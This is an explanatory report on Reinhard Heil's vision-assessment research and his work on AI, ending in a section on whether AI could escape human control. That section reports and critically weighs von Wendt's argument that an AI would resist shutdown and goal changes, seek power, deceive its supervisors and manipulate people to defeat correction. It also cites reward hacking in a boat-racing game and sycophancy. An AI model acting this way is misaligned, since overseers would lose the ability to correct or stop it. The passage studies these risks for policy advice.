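# Reinhard Heil on vision assessment and the futures imagined for artificial intelligence

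## What vision assessment is and how Heil came to use it

Vision assessment is a method for studying how people in the present use visions of the technological future. A vision is a hopeful or fearful account of the future that a technology will bring, which people use to argue, plan or cooperate. The method belongs to technology assessment (TA), which examines the possible social consequences of technologies in order to advise policymakers and the public. It was developed at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, Germany, where Reinhard Heil has worked on it with colleagues from the humanities and social sciences.

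Heil studied philosophy, sociology and literature at the Technical University of Darmstadt, according to his author record in the RelBib library catalogue. Much of his recent work concerns AI. He led ITAS's *Social trust in learning systems* project, which ran from 2020 to 2025, and has also led a project on whether AI could escape human control. His earlier publications on visions dealt with promises to improve the human body and mind.

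The usual name for that subject is human enhancement, which means raising human abilities with technology or drugs. *Die Debatte über »Human Enhancement«* (Coenen, Gammel and colleagues 2010), which Heil co-edited, collected essays on the history and philosophy that the ethical debate tended to leave out. *Zukünfte menschlicher Natur* ("Futures of human nature"; Heil and Coenen 2013) traced two traditions of such visions across more than a century. Eugenicists wanted to perfect people within the limits set by nature, and feared that the population would degenerate if the wrong people had the most children. The writers whom Heil and Coenen call technofuturists wanted to leave human nature behind. The British scientist J. D. Bernal went furthest, imagining in a 1929 essay that people would spend up to 120 years on dance, poetry and sex, then live on as brains in cylinders with artificial limbs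 and senses and, eventually, electrical links to other brains.

Heil and Coenen regard today's transhumanists, who hope to abolish ageing and to move minds onto computers, as Bernal's heirs. They argue that much of the ethical literature speculated about remote possibilities and ignored the ideology in the visions, although the debate was partly about present-day society and its pressure to perform. They conclude that TA should assess such visions in their own right, drawing on history and social theory. The article ends by noting an awkward link between these visions and TA's own origins, since Bernal and his fellow visionary H. G. Wells also helped to found modern science policy and the study of science and technology.

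### The trouble with technologies that barely exist

Researchers can assess an established technology by observing how people use it, but around 2000 this was hardly possible with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which ITAS runs, had to write a study of nanotechnology's potential and risks when hardly anyone could foresee either. People were already making many promises about it, though. In a 1999 brochure, the US government wrote of shaping the world atom by atom. The futurist K. Eric Drexler had been writing since the 1980s about tiny machines that would assemble matter and copy themselves. Others told stories in which the same machines brought about the end of the world.

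The TA community could not dismiss this as science fiction because research policymakers and serious newspapers were using the same images, as Andreas Lösch explains in his chapter of *Vision Assessment* (2022), by Frey, Dobroc and colleagues. Lösch is a sociologist who has led ITAS's basic research on the method. Observers worried that either inflated hopes or inflated fears could lead people to reject the technology.

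In an earlier essay, *Wie nimmt das ITAS Zukunft in den Blick?* ("How does ITAS look at the future?"), Lösch borrows a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann that helps clarify what researchers can study when something may never exist. "Future presents" are the states of affairs that will one day come about, which nobody can study yet. "Present futures" are the ideas about the future that circulate now in strategy papers, speeches and newspaper articles, and researchers can study these like any other social fact.

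In *Einleitung*, the introduction to the 2022 volume, Heil, Frey and colleagues define vision assessment as the study of debates about a new technology and the consequences of those debates, rather than the possible consequences of the technology itself. Heil is first author of the introduction, while Philipp Frey is listed first on the book and the later chapters have their own authors. The method suits what the field calls new and emerging science and technologies, which people credit with great transformative power even though their application is far off or may prove impossible.

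This use of "vision" is narrower than the everyday one. Someone who makes a forecast claims to know what will happen, and others can later check the claim against events. A scenario describes what would follow under certain conditions, so that a decision-maker can weigh a best case against a worst case, and a roadmap sets out the steps toward a goal. Unlike visions, both are meant to help people make decisions. Lösch considers visions too vague, speculative and contested to yield a scientifically grounded scenario. Hype is a surge of exaggerated expectations that draws attention and money to a technology. A vision can contribute to hype, but it can also circulate quietly for decades, as Bernal's did among his admirers.

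### From reading visions to watching people use them

Armin Grunwald proposed vision assessment in response to the nanotechnology visions. He became head of ITAS in 1999 and of TAB in 2002, according to TAB's *Porträt Armin Grunwald*. His version has three steps. In the analysis, the researcher works out how speakers in the media or in research policy give meaning to a technology that nobody has built. In the evaluation, the researcher identifies what those speakers assume about facts and values. For the promise of rebuilding the world atom by atom, the researcher would ask what evidence there is that anyone could do this and why complete control over matter should count as progress. The last step, which Grunwald called vision management, is to advise politicians and the public so that they can negotiate over the technology without mistaking a vision for a forecast.

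All of this examines the content of visions, and nanotechnology showed the limits of that approach. Heil and colleagues report that many of the stories about it were too futuristic and too vague to check against reality. More surprisingly, the stories' influence did not depend mainly on how realistic they were. Scientists, officials, investors and journalists argued about autonomous, self-replicating nanorobots, and these arguments affected funding, investment and public acceptance without anyone having to believe literally in the robots.

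Lösch's chapter describes how, up to about 2010, participants in research policy increasingly dropped the self-replicating machines as unrealistic. Funders turned to coatings, surfaces and instruments, regulators concentrated on the risks of nanomaterials and nanoparticles, and industry could now join in. The early promises remain unfulfilled, but Lösch argues that the visions were still extremely effective, because scientists and officials defined and justified real nanotechnology by contrasting it with the visions.

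That is a strong interpretation of one case. We cannot compare what happened with a history of nanotechnology without nanorobots, and better coatings might have attracted money anyway. In the earlier essay, Lösch notes that by "effect" he means a correlation between developments in a complex situation, not causation. The narrower finding, that people can organise a debate around a vision they think impossible, is better supported.

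If the content of a vision does not reveal its influence, researchers have to look at how people use it. ITAS set up a basic research project to do this in 2014. Its members use the term "socio-epistemic practices" for activities in which people produce knowledge relevant to a future technology and, in doing so, form new partnerships and take on new roles. Lösch, Heil and Schneider (2016) pointed out in *Visions As Socio-Epistemic Practices* that other scholars had already shown that visions matter in innovation, but mostly in retrospect. Advisers need to see a vision's influence while there are still decisions to make, so the project's members combined documents and interviews with observation, and sometimes took part in what they were studying.

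### The four functions

The group used these case studies to derive four functions that visions have in practice. Heil and colleagues list them in the introduction, and Lösch's chapter in the volume by Frey and colleagues explains them at length.

A vision can serve as an interface between future and present. When people compare their current situation with an imagined one, troubles that seemed diffuse become problems with a possible solution. The ITAS researchers saw this in German field experiments with smart grids, electricity networks that use information technology to balance supply and demand automatically. The existing system relied on central control, but wind and solar power fluctuate and come from many scattered places. The vision of a smart grid helped participants describe this mismatch as something to solve and name what their own region lacked, such as a bigger role for IT firms.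 The nanorobot stories worked poorly as an interface because their promoters portrayed the present as a standstill and announced a break with everything before it, with few links to existing laboratory work.

The nanorobots did, however, work very well as a medium of communication, because they were strange. Talk of machines that copy themselves unsettles people, who then want to know what is meant and whether it is serious. Scientists from different disciplines, companies and officials began to argue over what was technically feasible, commercially interesting and politically manageable. The vision's vagueness helped, since each side could interpret it from its own standpoint. Communication in this sense includes bitter controversy as well as agreement.

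The function of enabling cooperation goes beyond talk. In the smart-grid experiments, power suppliers, IT service providers, consumers and associations had to work together despite different interests and routines. They shared the idea of a smart grid but worked out its details differently from place to place, depending for instance on how many wind turbines or private producers a region had. This loosely shared idea allowed them to fit their contributions together in an experiment that nobody could plan in full. Consumers became "prosumers", who also generate electricity, and IT companies became more central to the system. Lösch remarks that earlier attempts to steer innovation directly with guiding images have had hardly any demonstrable successes, and he does not offer his account as a management technique.

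Activation, finally, means that a vision moves people to take a position and act. Christoph Schneider of ITAS studied this in FabLabs, workshops where people make things with 3D printers and other digital tools. He helped found the one in Karlsruhe and researched it as it grew. A diffuse vision of "openness" motivated people around the world to set up such workshops. They shared the enthusiasm but much less of the purpose, and their workshops varied enormously, from elite laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to commercial FabLabs inside corporations and grassroots hobbyist projects.

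Activation also involves pressure. When promoters present their vision as the only way to solve a problem, anyone who fails to contribute looks irresponsible. Opponents have to justify themselves and may need a vision of their own, and some people join in without conviction. Heil studied this pressure in scientific and media documents on Big Data, the large-scale collection and analysis of digital data, and in statements from a workshop of experts from research, industry, politics, data protection and non-governmental organisations. He found a vision of a calculable world that people could improve by prediction. The vision was vague about almost everything, but those who invoked it made researchers, companies and potentially every citizen responsible for collecting data and making it possible to combine them. They also treated data protection law as something to adjust accordingly. In *Responsibilization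 through visions*, Lösch, Heil and Schneider (2017) developed this into the general question of what responsibilities people create when they use a vision of the future.

Lösch writes that the four functions can always be found where visions affect innovation. But the group derived them from visions that had effects, so this is a weaker test than it sounds. He also allows that innovation can happen without any vision if something else performs the same functions. It seems best to treat the four as a checklist of where to look during fieldwork. They do not predict which vision will catch on. For that, Lösch turns to theories about a vision's surroundings, including models of hype cycles and accounts of economic and political power.

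### Truth and neutrality

Vision assessment focuses on how visions are used, but Heil and colleagues still consider it indispensable to appraise a vision realistically, based on the state of research and on current norms and values. They consider this appraisal insufficient on its own because it produces no knowledge about the vision's influence on society. They add that well-founded doubts about feasibility can change how a vision works in a debate, but do not always do so.

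This is a convincing defence of studying influence. A minister who learns that self-replicating nanorobots are impossible still does not know why so many serious people spent years discussing them. But the reply contains little about how to combine the two inquiries or which should come first, and that matters more for some visions than for others. An empty promise may at worst waste money. But when the vision is a warning, such as the one that AI could escape human control, studying who uses it and why cannot replace finding out whether it is correct.

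Heil and colleagues do not claim to be neutral. They say vision assessment always involves critically analysing society and intervening in it. They point out that experts, politicians, business associations and consultancies have far better means than civil society to spread their ideas of the future, and they want to make debates about the future more democratic.

The volume's last chapter, Frey and Schneider's *Transformatives Vision Assessment*, gives the fullest argument. They say that even analysts who only want to describe will change the debate. Their choice of topic directs attention, describing a neglected vision gives it an audience, and a question about ethics may lead engineers to revise their plans. Frey and Schneider therefore argue that analysts should disclose their values and reflect on them. They name their own as democracy and sustainability, and reject the idea that fairness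 means keeping an equal distance from all sides. Researchers may, for example, help employees and patients, who often lack the resources to develop and publicise their own visions.

ITAS has tried this kind of intervention in a 3D printing research cluster of more than 100 scientists at the universities of Karlsruhe and Heidelberg. The cluster publicly compared its technology to Gutenberg's printing press, but Lösch reports that this vision played only a small role in the laboratories. The ITAS team produced visions as well as studying them. It brought in other stories about 3D printing, on saving resources or strengthening communities, and developed scenarios with the scientists and with outsiders to make the researchers think about the social side of their work.

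Disclosure answers part of the objection, since readers who know an analyst's values can allow for them, but it gives an adviser no guidance on when to stop arguing. Frey and Schneider acknowledge in a footnote that advocating particular futures can partly close a debate that the method is supposed to open. Lösch (2017), in *Technology assessment of sociotechnical futures*, asks vision assessors to treat their own research and advice as socio-epistemic practices too, which at least requires them to consider the problem. Alexandra Hausstein, in her chapter of the 2022 volume, argues that researchers should question every attempt to lay claim to the future, a rule that would seem to apply to the futures Frey and Schneider prefer.

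## Promises about AI and the limits of language models

TA researchers approached AI much as they had approached nanotechnology, by trying to separate what the technology could do from what people hoped or feared it would do. Humm, Lingner, Jan C. Schmidt and Karsten Wendland described this task in *KI-Systeme*, their December 2021 introduction to a set of articles on AI in the TA journal *TATuP*. As guest editors, they asked TA to turn exaggerated public expectations and fears into realistic perspectives, and then to suggest how AI should develop in line with defensible goals and legitimate values. Heil led an article in the same issue on whether the correlations that AI finds in biomedical data can supply the justified knowledge that doctors need.

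Anyone who takes on this task needs a view of what is realistic, and that view can also go out of date. The editors had good reason to be sceptical, since famous predictions by AI's founders had failed. But the editors also wrote that every existing AI application was tailored to a special task, and that only the imitation of intelligence was improving. Less than a year later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people were soon using a single program to summarise, translate and write computer code.

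### How governments use promises about AI

Researchers can also leave feasibility aside and study what people do with the promises. Jascha Bareis, a member of Heil's project on trust in learning systems, and the media scholar Christian Katzenbach did this in *Talking AI into Being* (2021). They analysed 14 documents in which the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany set out their AI strategies, all but one from 2017 to 2020. They read the documents closely without regard to country, grouped the recurring themes and worked out how these formed a story. They name vision assessment as one of the traditions behind their method.

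Officials everywhere present AI in much the same way, as a force that is coming whatever anyone does, either because it breaks with all previous history or because it continues a glorious national past. They add that rival countries are competing for it, so prosperity and security depend on keeping up. The German government warned in its High-Tech Strategy that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". Yet the same officials also say the outcome is open and offer to lead. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is inconsistent, because leaders can do little to shape an unstoppable development.

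The governments promised very different futures. Germany focused on manufacturing, under the label "AI made in Germany", and invoked values such as self-determination. President Macron wanted AI to serve medicine and clean transport, and warned against technology becoming a form of control. The Trump administration promised to empower American workers by removing barriers to business. Chinese planners described systems that would detect psychological changes in groups and help keep society stable.

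Bareis and Katzenbach's boldest claim is that governments may become locked into the futures they announce. Governments fund these futures and write rules for them, and politicians stake their reputations on success, which makes it hard to change course. The quotations support the shared story well, but lock-in is harder to establish from strategy papers. Bareis and Katzenbach did not trace any budget from an announcement to a laboratory, and they write only that lock-in might occur. They also expect resistance, unforeseen obstacles and changes of government.

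The four functions of visions described earlier can help locate such effects. Schneider (2023) and ITAS colleagues wrote an orientation framework so that other researchers could carry out their own vision assessments. Bareis and Katzenbach do not use the four functions, so the following application to Germany's strategy is this report's own.

The German government used the strategy as an interface between future and present when it described the upheavals of digitalisation as a challenge to be met by harnessing AI's potential. As a medium of communication, the vision is as vague as the nanorobots were but much less strange. A manufacturer, a trade union and a data protection officer can all agree with a promise of security, efficiency, sustainability and self-determination, which may leave them little to argue about. "AI made in Germany" could enable cooperation by giving firms and research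 institutes a common label for different plans. Activation is easiest to see in the High-Tech Strategy, because if the fast beat the slow, a company that waits looks irresponsible. But these readings rest only on the wording. To find out whether the vision worked in these ways, a researcher would have to ask who changed their plans because of it and track how they spent the money.

### ChatGPT and false expectations

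Companies make promises about AI too. ITAS lists among the trust project's publications the introduction to a 2023 *TATuP* issue on technology hype, which dealt with bold expectations and overpromising, and Bareis's paper on ChatGPT, *Ask Me Anything! How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being* (2024). The paper's title applies the idea behind *Talking AI into Being*, that talk about a technology helps to bring it about, to a commercial product. But hype can hardly explain ChatGPT entirely, because anyone with an internet connection could test it within minutes, which was never possible with a self-replicating nanorobot.

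In April 2023, Heil discussed what people expected of ChatGPT in a talk to a network of universities. In *Einige ethische Implikationen großer Sprachmodelle* ("Some ethical implications of large language models"), Heil (2023) argues that many of the chatbot's apparent failures come from false expectations that its makers encouraged. During training, a large language model picks up statistical patterns in how words and parts of words follow one another, and it uses these patterns to produce new text. It does not look up answers in a store of articles and books, so Heil says it is not a large knowledge model. In his view, ChatGPT therefore always produces fiction, which matches reality to varying degrees. He cites a case in which it invented a sexual harassment scandal, named a real law professor as the accused and supplied a fake *Washington Post* article as evidence.

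Heil compares the providers' conduct to Tesla's marketing of its "Autopilot". OpenAI did warn that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information, but he thinks such small print mainly shifts responsibility to users. He thinks the real strength of language models is as interfaces between people and machines. When ChatGPT works with the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, for instance, it translates a question into a formal language, Wolfram Alpha computes the answer, and ChatGPT puts the result into words. ChatGPT may mistranslate the question, but this is the kind of task it is good at. Heil also warns that the private companies that control these interfaces can decide what information people see.

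Jutta Jahnel, a fellow member of the trust project, wrote *KI-Textgeneratoren als soziotechnisches Phänomen* ("AI text generators as a sociotechnical phenomenon", 2024) with Heil. They sort the risks of text generators into those for individuals, organisations and society. Their main concern for democracy is that convincing machine-written text will spread misinformation and help people manipulate elections. They also expect opinions to become more uniform, and question whether citizens will still be able to form political views independently. They found that European law dealt mostly with harm to individuals and organisations, and left generated misinformation largely to voluntary commitments. The EU's Digital Services Act covered the spread of illegal content on platforms, but not the models that generate text. One proposal they discuss would let users report problematic output to the developers.

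This is a survey of possible harms and does not estimate how often they occur. Its legal analysis covers a 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, and the Act has since become law. Jahnel returned to the subject in *Generative KI und Demokratie*, a study for the Austrian parliament by Nentwich, Bettin and colleagues (2025) that Heil did not co-author.

### Seven causes of error

In *Generative KI für TA* ("Generative AI for TA"; Eppler and Heil 2025), Heil and his ITAS colleague Wolfgang Eppler ask whether TA researchers should use such tools themselves. They start from the same distinction between language and knowledge. They add that models reproduce prejudices in their training texts, often in stronger form, and that it is usually impossible to trace exactly how a model produced an output. They therefore require outputs used to advise politicians to be comprehensible, traceable, controllable, coherent,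 non-discriminatory and explainable, with sources and data disclosed. Human experts might also struggle to meet all of these requirements, but politicians can at least question the experts.

The authors say there are at least eight structural causes of error and describe seven. The first is data quality. Most training data come from the internet and contain duplicates, machine-made text and contradictions about recent social developments. Nobody can check so much material for accuracy. The data also have gaps that users cannot see, where a model is likely to generalise wrongly. Providers clean the data but seldom explain how.

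Eppler and Heil call unwanted output, such as hate speech, "misalignment". Providers try to correct it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of questions and answers that people have assessed, and by adding instructions before each user's request. Eppler and Heil credit these methods with much of the chatbots' success. But fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Models also often classify things by features that people would ignore, such as a watermark on an image, so they can give the right answer for an irrelevant reason and make mistakes that no human would make.

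Another cause is that what a user types can conflict with what the model learned in training. If a user supplies the first few rows of a table, the model can often complete the rest, and such examples may improve its output more than fine-tuning does. But the model may repeat a false statement from the user's text, a tendency known as sycophancy. Nobody can predict whether the model will follow the user's text or its training.

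Under the heading of reproduction, Eppler and Heil explain that a model trains once on a fixed body of text and does not learn from its conversations. When society changes, people must write about the change before a provider can collect their texts and release a new model. AI therefore lags behind events and depends on people continuing to write. They connect this to the grounding problem, the question of how a system that only relates words to other words can refer to anything in the world.

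Eppler and Heil also argue that language models lack social perspectives. When people disagree about whether an action was right, they exchange arguments, consider the matter from each other's standpoint and take responsibility for what they say. Eppler and Heil draw on the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Robert Brandom to conclude that a system without this normative side cannot take part in a dispute about truth.

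The missing world model is a more practical problem. OpenAI's video generator Sora could imitate movements from its training videos but had no experience of the physical laws behind them, so objects sometimes disappeared or behaved incoherently. Simulated worlds respond to an agent's actions, but they lack the surprises of the real world.

The last cause the authors give is a weak ability to reason, which they define as drawing conclusions with common sense. They describe how a new OpenAI model, supposedly a breakthrough, gave a complicated and wrong answer to an altered version of a familiar river-crossing puzzle. They suppose that the model had been trained on similar puzzles and wrongly applied their structure to the new one.

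Eppler and Heil believe that these risks will persist as models improve, because the risks come from how developers build and train the systems. But several of the causes depend on one another. Eppler and Heil return to the lack of continuous learning when they discuss social perspectives, world models and reasoning. If developers overcame it, much of the argument would need revising, and Eppler and Heil note that researchers are working hard on it.

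### The claims in late 2026

The claim about reasoning has held up worst. AI systems have since found computer-checked proofs for open problems in mathematics, which a system that could only transfer the structure of familiar puzzles would be very unlikely to do. Eppler and Heil could reply that they meant common sense, which a mathematical proof does little to test, though their own example was a logic puzzle. The narrower claim that a system can reason very well about one problem and fail unexpectedly on another is still plausible.

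Heil's distinction between language models and knowledge models also needs narrowing. It describes what a model learns from text, but it does not limit what a larger system built around the model can discover. Computer-checked proofs fit his 2023 advice rather well. The AI does not have to be trustworthy because software can check its argument, much as Wolfram Alpha could do ChatGPT's sums, although here the AI also has to find the argument. In mathematics, at least, machine-written text can now add to what people know without a human author vouching for each line. TA has nothing comparable, because no software can certify that a report to parliament has weighed the evidence fairly.

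Reliability therefore differs from reasoning ability. If an AI system missed an important report when surveying the literature but wrote a fluent summary, readers could not detect the omission from the prose. That is a good reason to insist on traceable results, as Eppler and Heil do. Their remark that the problems persist despite all corrective measures is harder to accept, since they also credit those measures with much of the chatbots' success.

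Their point about data quality holds, because a model's successes do not show what its provider put into the training data or left out. Success in mathematics also does not show whether models can learn continuously, whether they will follow a user's text or their training, or how well AI can handle the physical world. The claim about social perspectives cannot be tested this way, because it concerns what it takes to be responsible for a statement, and a system can produce a correct proof without being responsible for anything.

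### Using the tools anyway

Eppler and Heil recommend generative AI to TA researchers as a source of ideas and as an aid, but only for people who can check the results. Their example is TAB's horizon scanning, which begins with a structured search through publications, websites and expert opinion. AI can help to group the findings and suggest ideas. It is most useful at the end, for turning notes into prose, making slides, correcting language and translating. Researchers still have to check an automatic literature review for missing or invented sources, and an interview transcript for errors. *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues, 2025) covers quality criteria and guidelines for using these tools in advice to parliaments.

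This advice still holds now that language models reason better, but it may become harder to follow. Heil warned in his 2023 talk that the better a system works, the less people check it and the more easily they overlook its mistakes. Agents that can do days of work in an hour also produce more than anyone has time to verify.

Eppler and Heil's final argument would apply even to a tool that made no mistakes. They think academics suffer from a fear of missing out and wrongly assume that more information is always better. Researchers come to understand a subject partly by reading closely, summarising and writing, and they may lose these abilities if lack of time leads them to hand this work to a machine. Eppler and Heil also claim that machines will never be able to relieve us of understanding. If they mean that nobody can understand something for someone else, that is also true of human assistants.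 If they mean that machines themselves will never understand, they need a stronger argument than the seven causes, some of which developers may yet remove.

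## Could AI escape control? The argument and Heil's questions

Heil discussed the fear that AI could escape human control with the German novelist Karl von Wendt in *Artificial intelligence out of control?* (2024), an interview in *TATuP*. Von Wendt earned his doctorate in 1988 with a thesis on AI, founded several AI start-ups and writes novels about the risks of AI under the name Karl Olsberg. Heil called him an activist, but von Wendt said he saw himself more as someone who informs the public.

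The argument is von Wendt's. Heil asked questions and raised objections, some borrowed from other critics, but did not say whether he believed in the danger. Von Wendt explains several steps of the argument more fully in *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, an earlier essay for scientists and politicians outside the field.

Von Wendt defines uncontrollable AI as a system that makes decisions automatically and can counter or evade everything people do to correct or prevent those decisions. It might be able to do this because it is more intelligent than people, or because it has spread through technical infrastructure like a virus and nobody can remove it. He thinks such a system would very probably destroy humanity's future if it pursued the wrong goal.

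### Why almost any goal could lead to conflict

The argument begins with an AI that has a goal and plans how to reach it, using a complex model of the world that includes the AI itself. Von Wendt's essay describes this as a loop in which the AI compares the current state of the world with the desired one, acts, measures the results and adapts its plan. He borrows Joseph Carlsmith's term "strategic awareness" for an AI's recognition that it is part of its own plan. Strategic awareness does not require consciousness. A route planner can find the way to Berlin without representing the computer it runs on, whereas a strategically aware AI would take into account that someone could switch its computer off.

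Such an AI cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown becomes an intermediate goal. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would then no longer pursue the original one. Power and influence would help with almost any task, and the essay also lists self-improvement as an intermediate goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. Von Wendt concludes that conflict is almost inevitable, since people want to be able to change an AI's goal and switch it off.

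Heil asked whether the AI would first have to develop its own goals and realise that exercising control would help achieve them. Von Wendt replied that any goal would be enough. This makes his argument more plausible, because he doesn't have to explain why a machine would become hostile or ambitious.

However, an AI's reason to resist shutdown may be very weak. An AI asked to book a train ticket by noon would gain little from seizing a data centre, and might miss the deadline if it tried. The thesis is more worrying for open-ended goals, where extra power remains useful. It also depends on the AI consistently pursuing one goal, which a language model responding to a series of requests may not do.

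Philosophers still disagree about how much follows from this reasoning. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines informal and formal accounts of why it may be hard to make a capable AI accept being switched off, and whether they strengthen the case for existential risk. It concludes that understanding the problem more clearly redirects the traditional arguments for that risk and may call them into question.

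### Loopholes and paperclips

Von Wendt also claims that nobody knows how to state a goal that is truly good for people and leaves no loopholes. He compares this to having a house built. Customers struggle to explain exactly what they want, the builder may prefer to do as little as possible for the money, and defects often appear only years later. Economists study such problems in principal-agent theory. Von Wendt expects all of them to be worse with AI, because we understand it less well than we understand people and cannot sue it.

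In a small example from his essay, an AI that was supposed to maximise its score in a boat-racing game steered in endless circles to collect bonus points and never completed the course. The consequences are more serious when a goal omits something people need. Von Wendt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an AI may push a forgotten variable to an extreme value. An AI with the goal of increasing its computing power, for instance, might cover the world with server farms and heat the planet. Its makers could rule that out explicitly, but they may not know every variable that matters, just as nobody knew about the danger of carbon dioxide when industrialisation began.

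Heil raised the best-known example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI tasked with making paperclips that evades human control so that nobody can stop it. He asked whether the current state of AI justified such thought experiments or whether they were science fiction. Von Wendt conceded that the example was deliberately exaggerated, but said the case for concern came from theory, not the technology. He thought he could describe a catastrophic solution for almost any goal Heil named.

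This answers only part of Heil's question. We can use theory to work out what would follow if an AI planned in the way von Wendt describes, but we need evidence about real systems to know whether any of them does. An AI also wouldn't necessarily choose a solution just because a novelist can imagine it. People manage with imperfect instructions all the time. A house with defects is usually still habitable, and the owner can have the roof repaired. A faulty goal threatens humanity only if nobody can correct it in time, so much depends on whether an AI could prevent people from correcting it.

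### What it would take to defeat correction

The essay describes a "game of dominance" between an AI and the people trying to stop it. To win, the AI would need only enough skill to beat its opponents in the situation at hand, not superiority in everything. In the interview, von Wendt suggests that long-term planning and a superhuman ability to manipulate people or technical systems might be enough. Even if such an AI couldn't fry an egg, it could get people to serve its goal, as a dictator does.

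Heil asked whether only general AI could lead to a loss of control, or whether existing kinds of specialised systems could too. Von Wendt agreed that human ability is a misleading yardstick. Later in the interview, though, he said that a specialised system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would never develop instrumental goals. He thought the danger came mainly from general AIs that could solve almost any problem and make long-term plans. These answers are compatible if "general" means able to plan and solve a broad range of problems, rather than having every human skill.

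But Heil's question also covers loss of control without instrumental convergence. Von Wendt himself mentions a military system that gets out of control and causes a world war. Such a system could be specialised and have no plan to preserve itself, yet might act too fast for officers to intervene. Research on shutdown resistance would do little to prevent this.

One proposed safeguard is to make an AI always ask people for feedback on its decisions. Von Wendt accepts that an AI would be controllable if this worked. He objects that people tend to trust an AI's decisions blindly, that the AI might deceive its supervisors, and that constant supervision would slow it down to human speed. The loss of speed is a drawback that a society could decide to accept if it took the danger seriously.

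Von Wendt doubted it would. He pointed to the recent power struggle at OpenAI, in which board members focused on safety lost to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said that blind greed had often defeated reason. Heil agreed "one hundred percent" and said greed was probably the only true anthropological constant.

### Heil's doubts about urgency

Von Wendt complained that Germany hardly took the danger seriously, although it was already high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain. Heil objected that TA researchers, the German Ethics Council and non-governmental organisations had all studied AI risks intensively. He agreed that uncontrollable AI received less attention, and von Wendt explained that he had meant only this risk. The subject has since reached the German parliament, where members of the far-right AfD put questions about autonomous AI behaviour to the federal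 government, which answered in July 2025 in *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025). The AfD members wrote that fundamental risks were no longer only theoretical, because experiments had begun to reveal them.

Heil's broadest challenge was to ask why loss of control should be treated as urgent when it was still very speculative. He noted that Elon Musk spoke of an existential threat, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun saw wild speculation based on studies with doubtful methods. The German commentator Sascha Lobo warned that AI companies benefited when people worried about speculative future risks and overlooked present ones.

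Von Wendt understood why people distrusted Musk and Altman, who were helping to create the danger they warned about. But he pointed out that more than 200 well-known scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. He wanted the public to stop speculating about these people's motives and to debate the arguments and facts for and against the risk.

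He is right that a warning can be both self-interested and true. But his own first reply was also about who was speaking. The signatures are good evidence that the fear is more than marketing, but they do not show how an AI would escape. Motives also matter when outsiders cannot check the facts, as when a company decides which of its failures to publish.

Heil said that TA avoids concrete claims about the more distant future, but asked von Wendt for a time horizon anyway. Von Wendt feared that the critical phase could begin within the decade. He cited Bengio, who had expected human-level AI in 20 to 50 years and a year later shortened his estimate to five to 20. Von Wendt argued that people should prepare for the possibility even if these dates were wrong. TA's caution about the distant future offers little guidance here, because the danger may arrive within the decade.

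Heil asked whether the duties in the planned EU AI Act, such as evaluating models and reporting serious incidents, would be enough. Von Wendt was sceptical because nobody understood how systems like GPT-4 reached their decisions. He favoured a moratorium on more advanced general AI and wanted investment to go into specialised systems instead. He also called for research into the necessary and sufficient conditions for AI to become uncontrollable, so that governments could draw clearer red lines.

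### The project at ITAS

ITAS was already planning research of this kind. It lists the interview among the publications of *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, a project that Heil led in 2024 and 2025 with funding from the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. Jahnel coordinated it, and Bareis and Clemens Ackerl were the other members. The team set out to organise and evaluate the arguments about loss of control, and to study the narratives and visions that give the fear its meaning, including how people use them.

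The team planned to start with a literature study, which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil published in 2026. This study would provide the basis for a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think. The team would then interview experts to help evaluate the results and relate them to Germany.

ITAS also commissioned outside experts. Its call for proposals, *Existential risk of AI: technical conditions*, listed Heil as the contact and offered up to 70,000 euros for a technical assessment. Proposals were due by the end of March 2025. ITAS wanted the report to focus on which conditions would have to be met for the scenarios to occur, and how far they had already been met, rather than on the scenarios themselves.

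ITAS asked the experts to distinguish carefully between verified knowledge, well-founded assumptions and conjecture. It did not define these terms in the call, but von Wendt's argument contains an example of each. It is verified that AI systems sometimes exploit badly stated goals, as in the boat race. It is a well-founded assumption that an AI with long-term plans would have some reason to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that it could overcome everything people tried against it. Someone can therefore accept the boat race as evidence without accepting the rest of the argument.

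In the call, ITAS asked detailed questions about instrumental convergence, which it describes as the assumption that all intelligent agents develop intermediate goals to achieve their objectives. It asked whether the thesis is an assumption or a necessary consequence of how advanced AI systems are built, whether there is any evidence for it, and how far current technology already allows AI to develop such goals. Stated this generally, the thesis is hardly controversial, since any planner needs intermediate steps. The dispute is over whether these steps will include self-preservation and acquiring resources, which ITAS lists as frequently mentioned examples.

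ITAS also asked whether it makes sense to test dangerous capabilities one at a time, and how anyone could detect a dangerous interaction between them. An AI might be harmless when it can only plan or only persuade, but not when it can do both. ITAS asked the experts to examine external conditions as well, such as access to resources and connections to other systems, and to judge whether proposed countermeasures were feasible.

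A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Open call existential risk of AI technical conditions*, advertised the job as a way to estimate "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe. ITAS did not ask for that number. An account of which conditions are already met would be more useful to an adviser than a probability, because readers could update it as the technology changed.

Neither the Delphi results nor the finished technical assessment appears to have been published. The ITAS project page listed neither in July 2026, and searches in German and English found neither. A parallel ITAS project on systemic risks has produced two commissioned assessments, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) and a study of environmental risks by Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports a separate three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts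 rated 24 AI risks. Such ratings can help governments set priorities, but they are no substitute for examining the arguments, as Heil's team had planned to do.

### Misbehaving agents

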